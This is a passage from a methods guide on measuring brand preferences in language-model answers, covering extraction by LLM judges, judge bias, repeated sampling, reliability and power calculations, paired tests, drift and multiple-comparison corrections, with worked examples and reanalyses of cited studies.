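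A fixed list also can't find a brand that isn't on it. For *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026), Żatuchin built the list from the answers, by collecting capitalised words and having a model sort them. The program first discarded most single-word names that appeared only once, including GoHighLevel, which one answer had listed among CRM products. Restoring the discarded names that the model accepted changed the brands recorded for 10.6% of the 4,500 answers. Sorting all the names again changed them for 50%, though some changes may not have been corrections. Filtering out rare names could make a model seem to favour well-known brands more than it does.

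### Extraction by language models

A language model can recognise brands that aren't on a predefined list and can distinguish a recommendation from a warning, but its errors are less predictable. For ChoiceEval, the audit of brands and cultures, Rienecker and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on each answer to extract the top five recommendations. They kept the five names extracted most often and broke ties by their order in the extracted lists.

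Voting corrects most random errors. If each extraction had an independent 10% chance of missing a brand, at least three of the five would miss it only about 0.9% of the time. But if GPT-4o misreads a phrase the same way every time, all five votes are wrong.

Rienecker and colleagues merged variants such as "Paris" and "Paris, France" by hand after the vote. If three extractions had written "Japan Airlines" and two had written "JAL", both names could have made the top five and pushed out another airline. Merging before the vote would have prevented this. A person checked 15 questions per topic and agreed with every list, but that result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 18% for any one topic.

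Jack and colleagues' study of reworded requests required agreement between two judges from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. When the judges read the same answer, their lists of recommended brands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.65 to 0.67. Two lists of five with that score share about four brands. Brand lists from two runs of the same prompt had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.61, so some of the apparent variation between answers could come from the judges. Auditors can measure this by having the judges score the same answer twice.

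Requiring both judges to agree removes brands that only one found, but it also misses real recommendations, as Jack and colleagues acknowledge. The loss may be larger for obscure brands. If each judge independently recognises a famous brand 95% of the time and an obscure one 70% of the time, both judges recognise the famous brand 90% of the time and the obscure one 49% of the time, which widens the gap in detection from 25 points to 41.

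Judges often find the same brand but disagree about what to call it. In Żatuchin's study of brand discovery, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the brands in each of 600 answers twice, and the two lists were identical for only 281 answers. The F1 score (here, twice the number of matching entries divided by the total number of entries in both lists) was 0.908 when the names had to match and 0.975 when the entries only had to refer to overlapping words in the answer. Much of the disagreement was therefore about labels, such as whether to use a parent company's name, and a written list of accepted names could settle it.

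### Refusals, empty answers and ties

Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 times whether it would recommend brand A, and it answers yes 60 times, answers no 20 times and refuses to answer 20 times. For brand B, it answers yes 70 times and no 30 times. If the auditor excludes refusals, A leads by 75% to 70%. If refusals count as failures to recommend, B leads by 70% to 60%. The auditor should report the refusal rate for each brand and show the result both ways.

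Researchers must also decide whether to exclude empty answers or count them as naming no brand. In the first round of Żatuchin's study of 50 brands, GPT-5.2 returned 136 empty answers, 83 of them to questions that compared brands. With empty answers excluded, 81.6% of questions had at least one brand that appeared in 80% or more of the answers. The figure fell to 76% when they were counted.

Ties such as "either would be fine" also need a rule. If a model gives that answer 98 times and picks brand A twice, discarding the ties gives A a share of 100%. Counting each tie as half a choice for each brand gives A 51%, which describes the model's behaviour much better.

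### When the judge favours a brand

A model used as a judge may have its own brand preferences. In ChoiceEval, for example, GPT-4o was both the extractor and one of the three models tested.

*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a direct test for this. A model rates the same financial text from 1 to 5 with and without the company's name, and the company-specific bias is

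β = score with the name − score without it

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) applies the same idea by inserting the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences. A reliable judge would give a sentence the same score whichever name it contained, so the paper measures bias by how inconsistent the scores are.

Labels can even reverse a judgement. *Structured but Fragile*, a 2026 study of cybersecurity decisions, had language models score strategies for defending a network. In the study's worst case, a poor strategy labelled "optimal defender" scored higher than the best strategy did under a neutral label.

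An example shows how such a judge can create the effect that the audit is looking for. Let p be the true share of answers that recommend a brand, t the share of those that the judge counts correctly, and f the share of the other answers that it wrongly counts. The measured share is

m = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Suppose the model under test recommends both brands in 60% of answers, but the judge reads ambiguous praise more generously for brand A.

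| | True share | Recommendations counted | Other answers wrongly counted | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 60% | 95% | 15% | 63% |
| Brand B | 60% | 85% | 5% | 53% |

The audit would report a 10-point preference for A, all of it from the judge.

Masking brand names before scoring reduces the risk that the judge model's own brand preferences affect the scores. The auditor finds the brand names, merges variants of the same name, and replaces them with codes such as "Brand 1" and "Brand 2" before asking the judge which brands the answer recommends. The auditor should assign the codes at random for each answer, in case the judge favours a particular code. Masking also has to cover product names and slogans, since "Galaxy" clearly identifies Samsung. To test the mask, the auditor can ask another model to guess the hidden brands.

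*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) uses the average fall in scores after masking to measure how much a judge relies on names. In a brand audit, a larger fall for A than for B would suggest that the unmasked scores favour A.

### A sentiment study and its revision

Masking brand names doesn't help if the scoring tool works differently across languages. In *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 12,933 answers that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity gave in eight languages about 20 Central and Eastern European brands. An automatic classifier scored each answer's sentiment from −1 to 1, and a statistical model divided the variance in the scores among brand, language, model, prompt and a remainder. Language accounted for 26.49% of the variance and brand for 1.46%.

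The first version, from July 2026, treated this mainly as a finding about the answers. It called language the largest systematic source of variation and said a single answer reveals almost nothing about how brands rank. It also described a "bilingual penalty", in which a brand's standing changes with the language of the question, and advised auditors to use their budgets for more languages and models rather than for repeats beyond five.

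For the November revision, Żatuchin repeated the analysis without English. Language's share of the variance fell to 5.07%, and the total variance fell by 65.08%, so removing English eliminated about 93% of the variance attributed to language. The classifier had scored 591 of the 1,620 English answers (36%) as negative, compared with 77 of the 11,313 answers in the other seven languages (0.7%).

The English answers may really have been more critical. But the classifier was trained to score sentiment on tweets, which are much shorter than these answers, and it read only the first 2,000 characters of each answer. Its input didn't specify which brand to score, so criticism of a competitor could lower the score of the brand in the question. It may also have been less accurate in some languages. A classifier that detected criticism in English but missed it in Latvian would produce this pattern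 even if the answers were equally critical.

The low share for brand has a similar problem. The classifier scored 91.9% of all answers as exactly neutral, so scores could differ little between brands.

*The Language Blind Spot*, another study by Żatuchin, also found that English answers scored as the most negative of 12 languages. This is weak support because it used a closely related classifier. *The Language Blind Spot* warns that the classifier scores long, list-style answers as more negative than a person would, and the study's English answers were longer than, for example, the Finnish ones.

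In the revised paper, Żatuchin writes that the results "diagnose sensitivity in an automated measurement pipeline" and don't establish that English answers are more negative about brands. Żatuchin adds that claims about brand sentiment across languages need a multilingual validation sample, but the revision added no human coding. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how brands appear in AI answers, so the narrower conclusion goes against the author's commercial interest.

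Auditors can separate the two explanations by translating a sample of the English answers into the other languages and scoring both versions. If a careful translation scores differently from its original, the classifier is at least part of the cause.

### Checking the scores

An auditor can check a scoring method against people's judgements as follows.

1. Write the coding rules before reading the results, including the accepted names for each brand and the treatment of sub-brands, conditional recommendations, refusals and ties.
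2. Draw a random sample of complete answers for each brand and language. Include answers in which the scorer found nothing, because checking only its matches can't reveal what it missed.
3. Have two people code the sample separately, with the brand names masked, and record how often they agree before they settle their differences.
4. Calculate the share of real recommendations that the scorer counted and the share of other answers that it wrongly counted, separately for each brand.
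5. Score both sides of every pair with the same model version, instructions and settings, in mixed batches. Anyone who corrects scores by hand should apply the same checks to both brands, since rereading only the surprising answers would pull the results towards what the auditor expected.

The error rates from the fourth step allow a correction:

p = (m − f) / (t − f)

For brand A in the earlier example, this gives (63 − 15) / (95 − 15), or 60%, and brand B's corrected share is also 60%. The correction is accurate only if the estimated error rates are. If the scorer finds 90 of 100 hand-coded recommendations, the 95% margin of error on its detection rate is about 6 points, so that sample is too small to support a claim of a 3-point preference.

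If the scorer makes errors at the same rates for both brands, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by t − f, where t is the share of real recommendations it counts and f is the share of other answers it wrongly counts. With t at 90% and f at 10%, a 20-point preference would shrink to 16 points, but on average the errors wouldn't create a preference where none existed.

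## Repeated sampling and statistical power

Each answer is a random draw, so an auditor has to ask each question more than once. The number of answers required depends on whether the auditor wants to describe the model's response to one prompt or its general preference.

### One shopping question, many answers

The SparkToro and Gumshoe study that collected headphone requests in people's own words also tested fixed prompts. According to Search Engine Journal, hundreds of volunteers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search 12 prompts in November and December 2025, asking for recommendations of everything from chef's knives to cancer hospitals. They ran each prompt 60 to 100 times per platform and collected 2,961 answers. ChatGPT and Google gave the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. Claude was slightly more likely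 to repeat a list but less likely to repeat the order.

As with the reworded headphone requests, a model with strong preferences could still produce these figures. Suppose five brands each have an independent 90% chance of appearing in an answer, and 20 others each have a 20% chance. Two answers agree about a 90% brand 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and about a 20% brand 68% of the time. The chance that they agree about all 25 is

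0.82⁵ × 0.68²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 6,000, although the same five brands dominate the answers.

Rand Fishkin of SparkToro concluded that the percentage of answers that include a brand is a more consistent measure than the brand's rank. The leading cloud computing providers, for example, appeared in most answers. Rank is less stable partly because a list has many possible orders. A model that always named the same five brands in random order would produce a given order once in 120 answers on average.

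Appearance rates are imprecise at these sample sizes. If a brand appears in half of 100 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and with 60 answers it is about 13. The volunteers also used their own accounts and settings, so some of the variation came from differences between users.

Search Engine Land's *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility* removed most of those differences. Its author, Mike Sonders, ran 12 prompts about business software 100 times each through the free version of ChatGPT while logged out. An average answer named about 10 brands, but 100 answers to the same prompt named 44 different brands in total. Only about five brands appeared in at least 80% of the answers. In crowded markets such as accounting software, 72% of the brands appeared in less than 20% of the answers.

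Sonders, who founded a company that sells an AI search tool, says a reliable score takes dozens of runs or more. He suggests five as a practical compromise, enough to sort brands by whether they appear in under 20% of answers, 20% to 80%, or over 80%. But a brand with a true rate of 50% will appear in at least four of five answers, and so look dominant, 19% of the time.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation

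Identical prompts often get different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different totals. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists this kind of hardware effect among the main sources of instability in test results.

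In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which Atil and colleagues ran eight benchmark tasks ten times each on five models at temperature 0. Accuracy varied between runs for every combination of task and model. The variation was small compared with the differences between tasks, but it may matter more in an audit of near-tied brands.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that it can move variation from repeated runs of a prompt to differences between prompts. To apply Miller's example to brands, suppose that at temperature 1 the share of brand A varies evenly between 0% and 100% across many wordings. At temperature 0, each wording gives A either every time or never, and the variance between wordings triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Running each wording more times can't reduce that variance. The average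 can also change. If A's share varies evenly between 33% and 100% at temperature 1, its average is 67%, but at temperature 0 the average rises to 75% because the model always picks A for wordings in which its share was above half.

### Why 100 runs are not 100 tests

If brand A wins 70 of 100 runs of the prompt "Which one should I buy?", the 95% confidence interval for its share is about 61% to 79%. This interval applies only to that wording and does not measure the model's preference across wordings.

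Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not in generalized accuracy. An audit can legitimately aim at either measure, but a headline such as "the model favours brand A" is a claim about the wider population of questions.

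Treating every run as an independent test of that claim makes the result look far too precise. Miller found the same problem in benchmarks with related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in many languages. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), a brand audit of 37,000 runs, also found wider intervals after grouping the answers by prompt.

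The two approaches gave very different results in one of Żatuchin's comparisons. Gemini answered ten requests each for Valentine's gifts for a husband, boyfriend, wife and girlfriend, which gave 20 answers for men and 20 for women. It named an average of 11.3 brands for men and 12.9 for women. A regression that grouped the answers by recipient gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true effect) of 0.089, but it used only four groups. An exact test that reassigned the male and female labels by recipient, rather than by answer, gave 0.67. There are six ways to label two of four recipients as male, so the smallest possible p-value from that test is 2/6, or 0.33. The difference could therefore reach significance on the exact test only with more kinds of recipient, however many times each request was run.

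### Reliability and the pilot rule

A cell is one combination of prompt, model and condition. Within-cell variance measures how much runs in the same cell differ, and between-cell variance measures how much the cells' true averages differ. Averaging over more runs per cell reduces the effect of within-cell variance on the results but does not change between-cell variance.

Reliability, written G, is the between-cell variance as a share of the total variance in the measured averages. With σ_c² for the variance between cells, σ_e² for the variance within them and n runs per cell,

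G = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_e² / n)

G runs from 0 to 1. It is also the correlation to expect if the auditor measured every cell again with n new runs and compared the two sets of averages. Researchers often treat 0.8 as an acceptable level. Setting G to 0.8 and multiplying out gives

0.8 σ_c² + 0.8 σ_e² / n = σ_c²

0.8 σ_e² / n = 0.2 σ_c²

n = 4 σ_e² / σ_c²

G reaches 0.8 when the number of runs per cell equals four times the within-cell variance divided by the between-cell variance. For a G of 0.9, the multiplier is nine. The auditor can estimate both variances from a pilot of about ten runs per cell and calculate how many runs the full audit needs.

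### The Dice Roll paper and its correction

Żatuchin's paper tries to turn these formulas into a standard procedure for brand audits. It reanalyses five earlier studies with about 190,000 observations of more than 270 brands. In those studies, researchers ran each prompt 5 to 40 times and chose the number based on budget or intuition.

The first version, from September 2026, recommended five to seven runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 to confirm a finding and 15 to 20 for rigorous results. It based these numbers on a G of 0.58 at five runs, 0.74 at ten and 0.81 at 15. The second version withdraws both the recommendations and the G values. The published values match the output of a synthetic data generator in the analysis notebook, where a later step had replaced the real study files with generated data. A test for changes over time used the real files, but it read a field that counted occurrences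 of the word "Research" in each answer. The first version also quoted power figures that no code in the project computes, and a set of reliability coefficients that Żatuchin couldn't reproduce.

The corrected figures come from two of the five studies. The first covered 50 brands and is the one in which a program had matched "EY" inside "they". Three models each answered its 250 questions five times, and the new analysis uses the corrected brand counts. The second used Valentine's requests, which were five versions of one question with different recipients. Both analyses measure the number of brands named in an answer, on a logarithmic scale.

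| | 250 different questions, three models | Five versions of one question, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between cells | 0.414 | 0.006 |
| Variance within cells | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| G at five runs | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 95% interval for G | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.00 to 0.52 |
| Runs needed for a G of 0.8 | 1 | 56, with no upper limit |

The variance within cells is almost the same in both columns, so repeated answers were about equally noisy. G differs because the variance between cells is about 70 times larger for the 250 questions. Those questions covered five industries, and some led the models to name many more of the tracked brands than others did. Five runs were plenty to tell such questions apart. The Valentine's requests all led Gemini to name similar numbers of brands, so there was little difference to measure.

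If a model treats five versions of a question identically, the variance between them is zero and so is G, however many runs the auditor adds. A low G is therefore not a sign that a model is erratic. In 35% of Żatuchin's resamples of the Valentine's data, the estimated variance between versions was zero, so the number of runs needed can't be determined from these data.

The high figure of 0.96 is less useful for brand preferences than it looks, because it describes how many brands an answer names, not which ones. Two answers could each name five brands and have none in common. A name swap also compares two nearly identical prompts, so it is much more like comparing the five versions of one question than comparing the 250 different questions.

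The pilot rule has better support than the fixed run counts. After preregistering the analysis plan, Żatuchin tested the rule on three of other researchers' datasets. In one of them, ChatGPT had taken the Political Compass Test 100 times under each of five personas. The variances from the first ten rounds predicted the reliability of averages over 20 and 50 rounds to within 0.04. Across all three datasets, 37 of 39 predictions came within the agreed margin of 0.05, and the other two partly succeeded. No single run count worked everywhere. Most models in the second dataset had a G of at least 0.8 with five runs, but one small Qwen model had a G of 0.07.

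None of the three datasets concerns brands, because Żatuchin found no public brand data with repeated prompts from any other group. All five reanalysed studies are Żatuchin's own, and Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product. An independent test on brand recommendations would therefore be valuable. A human check of the Valentine's counts would also be valuable, because they come from an unverified dictionary search.

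### The power to detect a difference

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. High reliability doesn't guarantee high power. A set of cells can have a G of 0.96 because a few questions differ enormously, even when five runs are far too few to detect a modest difference between two particular prompts.

Żatuchin simulated the simplest audit, with one model, one prompt and two conditions, and measured effect size with Cliff's delta. Delta is the probability that a random answer from the first condition names more brands than a random answer from the second, minus the probability that it names fewer. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model picks brand A, delta is the difference between the two conditions' shares of "yes" answers. By a common convention, a delta of 0.474 is a large effect, which for a yes-or-no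 outcome means a gap of about 47 percentage points.

| Effect (Cliff's delta) | Power at 5 runs per condition | Power at 10 runs | Runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.147) | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.08 | More than 40 |
| Medium (0.33) | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.22 to 0.32 | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.43 to 0.63 | 15 to 25 |

The ranges cover different assumptions about how many brands the answers name. The power figures are for the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the answers. An audit with five runs per condition would miss even a large effect more than 80% of the time. With three runs per condition, the test can't reach the 5% level, because six answers can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1.

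Żatuchin also simulated audits that pool eight prompts and three models. With five runs of each, these audits detected a medium effect 97% of the time. Żatuchin treats this rate as an upper bound for an audit of a single prompt. The result also shows how much power an auditor can gain by spreading the runs over more prompts, as long as the effect is similar in all of them.

### A sample-size example

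Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours brand A in a forced choice between two brands. The auditor lists each brand first in half of the runs, so a model with no preference would pick A 50% of the time. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 60%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.6, the number of independent answers is

n = [ 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

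n = (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01 ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

These 194 answers have to be independent, which would mean 194 different wordings with one run each. An auditor who repeats each wording gets less information from every extra run, because runs of the same wording resemble one another. The within-wording correlation, ρ, measures that resemblance. It is the variance between wordings divided by the total variance. With m runs of each wording, the auditor has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

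design effect = 1 + (m − 1) ρ

With 20 runs per wording and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The auditor needs 194 × 4.8, or about 930 answers, which takes 47 wordings. A correlation of 0.2 means that A's true share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. This is plausible but far from certain, so the auditor should check it in a pilot.

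The next table keeps the correlation at 0.2 and varies the number of runs, rounding up to whole wordings.

| Runs per wording | Design effect | Wordings | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 70 | 350 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 55 | 550 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 47 | 940 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 41 | 4,100 |

With fewer than 39 wordings, no number of runs is enough. Miller reaches a similar conclusion about repeating benchmark questions. In his example, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but even unlimited sampling can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

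The pilot rule gives a different result for the same data. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance within wordings is four times the variance between them, so a G of 0.8 requires 16 runs per wording. That many runs is right for reporting which wordings favour A and which favour B, but an auditor who only needs the average should use fewer runs per wording and more wordings.

Cost is rarely a reason to collect fewer short answers. Żatuchin assumes a price of half a cent per answer, so 940 answers would cost $4.70. Writing 47 natural wordings of the same request is probably harder than paying for the answers.

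Some audits compare two separate prompts, such as "Would you recommend brand A?" and "Would you recommend brand B?" The share of yes answers is then uncertain for both brands, and detecting a difference between 60% and 50% takes about 388 independent answers per brand. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing test results, does this calculation and can also simulate cases in which both sides answer the same questions and their results are correlated.

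The auditor should set the number of wordings and runs before seeing which brand is ahead, because stopping as soon as the difference looks significant produces more false findings. An audit of many brands also needs a significance threshold stricter than 5%, and therefore a larger sample.

### Analysing paired answers

Swapping the brand name in a prompt gives the auditor two answers to each wording, one for each brand. In an invented example, an auditor asks whether the model would recommend a pair of headphones, using 200 wordings and running each wording once per brand.

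| | Brand B recommended | Brand B not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Brand A recommended | 110 | 35 |
| Brand A not recommended | 15 | 40 |

The model recommends A in 72.5% of its answers and B in 62.5%. In 150 of the pairs it treated the two brands alike, so those pairs don't favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the other 50. If the name had no effect, A and B should each win about half of them. With b for the pairs that only A wins and c for those that only B wins, the test statistic is

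(b − c)² / (b + c) = (35 − 15)² / 50 = 8

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.005. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 72.5% with 62.5% would get about 0.03. The pairing helps because some wordings lead the model to recommend almost anything and others make it cautious, and comparing the brands within each wording removes that variation. By Miller's formula, if two equally variable sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what an unpaired analysis would give.

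The standard McNemar's test needs one pair per wording. If the auditor has 20 runs of each brand for each wording, matching run 7 for A with run 7 for B is arbitrary, because those two runs have no special connection. The auditor should instead subtract B's share from A's for each wording and analyse the differences, with the number of wordings as the sample size.

If the wordings come in groups, for example ten about headphones and ten about batteries, the auditor has to decide which level the conclusion is about. For a claim about products in general, the product categories are the independent units. A clustered bootstrap therefore draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average preference each time. The middle 95% of several thousand of these averages forms the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*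 (Kaplan, 2026) uses this method on a test that asks each question in six paraphrases, and resamples the questions rather than the paraphrases.

A mixed model estimates the preference and the variation between wordings together. For a forced choice, it can take the form

log-odds of picking A = β + u_w

where β is the preference under a typical wording and u_w is the amount by which wording w differs from it. The software estimates β and the variance of u_w from all the runs at once. The same approach can include terms for the language model, the persona and the order of the brands. NIST's tests on 22 models found that well-specified mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but they rest on more assumptions about the data.

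*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares test results with and without web search, uses a mixed model that gives each prompt its own baseline. In a name swap with separate prompts for each brand, such a baseline accounts for wordings that make the language model more generous to both brands. The mixed model also has to let the brand effect vary between wordings, because the baseline doesn't account for wordings that help one brand more than the other. For yes-or-no outcomes, the auditor should model the log-odds rather than use a linear model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that linear models of pass-or-fail results attribute too much of the variance to noise, which would make G look too low.

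Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. The worst case, which is common in brand audits, is when a model picks the same brand in every run. If it does so in 20 runs out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, but a model with a true share of 86% would also do this about one time in twenty. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

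### Claims of no preference

If a model picks brand A in 11 of 20 runs, the difference from an even split is not statistically significant. The model may still have a preference, since A's true share could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Small audits often miss real preferences for this reason.

The auditor needs an equivalence test to support a claim of neutrality. The auditor first chooses the largest preference that would be too small to matter, say 5 percentage points on either side of 50%, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. At the 5% level, the data rule it out if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the range.

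If the true share is exactly 50%, the auditor needs about 860 independent answers for an 80% chance of passing the test, more than four times as many as in the earlier example. With 20 runs per wording and a correlation of 0.2, the total rises to about 4,100 answers over 206 wordings. A wider margin requires fewer answers but supports a weaker claim, so the auditor has to choose the margin before collecting data and justify the choice.

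Kaplan uses equivalence bounds to measure whether further training has changed a model's behaviour, and reports how large a change could remain undetected. He first compares two independent samples from the unchanged model, much like a placebo pair in a brand audit, and checks that the measured difference is about zero. On two small open-weight models, the method could reliably detect changes of a few percentage points. An audit that finds no brand preference should also report the smallest preference it could have detected.

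### Drift

A model's behaviour can change during an audit, which researchers call drift. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even when an auditor requests a fixed version, the provider can change the software or hardware that runs it.

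Drift is the main reason to send the two sides of a pair in random order. Suppose a model recommends both brands in 60% of answers before an update and in 70% afterwards. An auditor who tested brand A before the update and brand B after it would report a false 10-point preference for B. If the auditor instead sends both prompts in each pair within minutes of each other, and half of the pairs run before the update, both shares come out at about 65%.

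Interleaving can't help if the update changes the preference. If A leads by 20 points before an update halfway through the audit and by nothing after it, the audit will measure a 10-point lead that neither version had. The auditor should therefore record the time and model version of every answer and compare the gap in the first half of the audit with the gap in the second. This check is weak because the standard error of the change is twice that of the overall gap, so an audit just large enough to detect a 10-point preference can detect only changes of 20 points or more.

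In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) tried to separate drift from chance. They sent prompts based on popular Swiss searches to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode daily for about eight weeks, then repeated the same prompts up to ten times within a day. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the brands in two answers.

| Product area | Consecutive days | Within 24 hours |
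|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Consumer electronics | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Sporting goods | 0.45 | 0.33 |

If the systems had drifted noticeably from day to day, answers from consecutive days would have been less alike than answers from the same day. The answers from consecutive days were more alike, so something else must have differed between the two rounds of data collection. The cited websites were about equally similar in both. Schulte and colleagues conclude that chance explains most of the variation, which fits these results for short periods. But comparing consecutive days is a poor way to detect a lasting update, because only one pair in the series would have one day before the update and one day after it.

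Żatuchin found no sign of drift in the Valentine's requests, which took 36 minutes to run. In the Political Compass data, which took much longer to collect, answers changed between the first and second half of the rounds in 16% of cells, compared with none for a set of politically neutral questions. Short audits are therefore less exposed to drift, and the best way to find out whether a preference has lasted is to repeat the whole audit some weeks later. The comparison has to allow for sampling error in both audits. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) warns that an apparent rise or fall in how often AI search cites a website may be only noise.

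## Testing many brands at once

An audit that compares every pair of 20 brands runs 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 tests. If the model has no preference between any of the brands, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false finding, so the auditor should expect 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false findings on average. Repeating the tests under more conditions increases this number in proportion to the number of conditions.

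| Design | Tests | Expected false findings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 brands, every pair | 190 | 9.5 |
| The same with 3 personas | 570 | 28.5 |
| And 2 languages | 1,140 | 57 |
| And 4 models | 4,560 | 228 |
| And 2 metrics, such as first choice and any recommendation | 9,120 | 456 |

If an auditor runs all 9,120 tests and publishes only the ten most striking results, those ten still have to be judged against all 9,120, and readers can't do that if they don't know about the other tests. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, give an example from a survey of 2,000 Americans. In 2007 Kanazawa reported that 52% of the babies born to "very attractive" participants were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. But Kanazawa could have split the survey's five-point attractiveness scale at a different point, and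 the survey had three waves of data. Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons, enough to make one result like this unsurprising.

A brand auditor makes similar choices, such as whether to exclude refusals or count second-place recommendations. Making them after seeing the model's answers raises the risk of a false finding, even with only one test, because different answers would have led to a different test. Gelman and Loken call this "the garden of forking paths" in an essay that *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) cites.

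### Three corrections on eight p-values

Suppose an auditor tests eight brands and sorts the results from smallest to largest p-value. The p-values below are invented. The other columns show the threshold each p-value must meet under three common corrections.

| Brand | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
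| C | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| D | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| E | 0.028 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| F | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| G | 0.210 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| H | 0.640 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

Without any correction, the auditor would report six brands, A to F.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here eight, and applies the result, 0.625%, to every brand. Only brand A passes. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false finding is at most 8 × 0.625% = 5%.

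In Holm's procedure, the auditor first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8. If it passes, the auditor compares the next one with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6, and stops at the first failure. A and B pass and C fails, so the auditor reports A and B. Holm's procedure has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never leads the auditor to report fewer brands, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05/8, starting from the largest. H, G and F fail. E passes because 0.028 is below 0.03125. The auditor therefore reports E and every brand with a smaller p-value. That includes C, even though its p-value of 0.020 is above its own limit.

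Bonferroni and Holm limit the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false finding. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate. *The false discovery rate (FDR) of multiple tests* (Benditkis, Heesen and Janssen, 2015) defines this as the expected proportion of rejections that are false. An auditor who reports 40 pairs at a 5% false discovery rate should expect about two of them to be false, but can't tell which. That is acceptable for a shortlist the auditor will retest, but Holm is safer for a public claim that a model disfavours a named company.

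### The cost in power

A stricter limit makes real preferences harder to detect. With Bonferroni over 190 pairs, each p-value has to be below 0.05/190, or about 0.00026, which raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 3.65. Detecting a 60% share with 80% power then takes

n = (3.65 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)² / 0.01 ≈ 500

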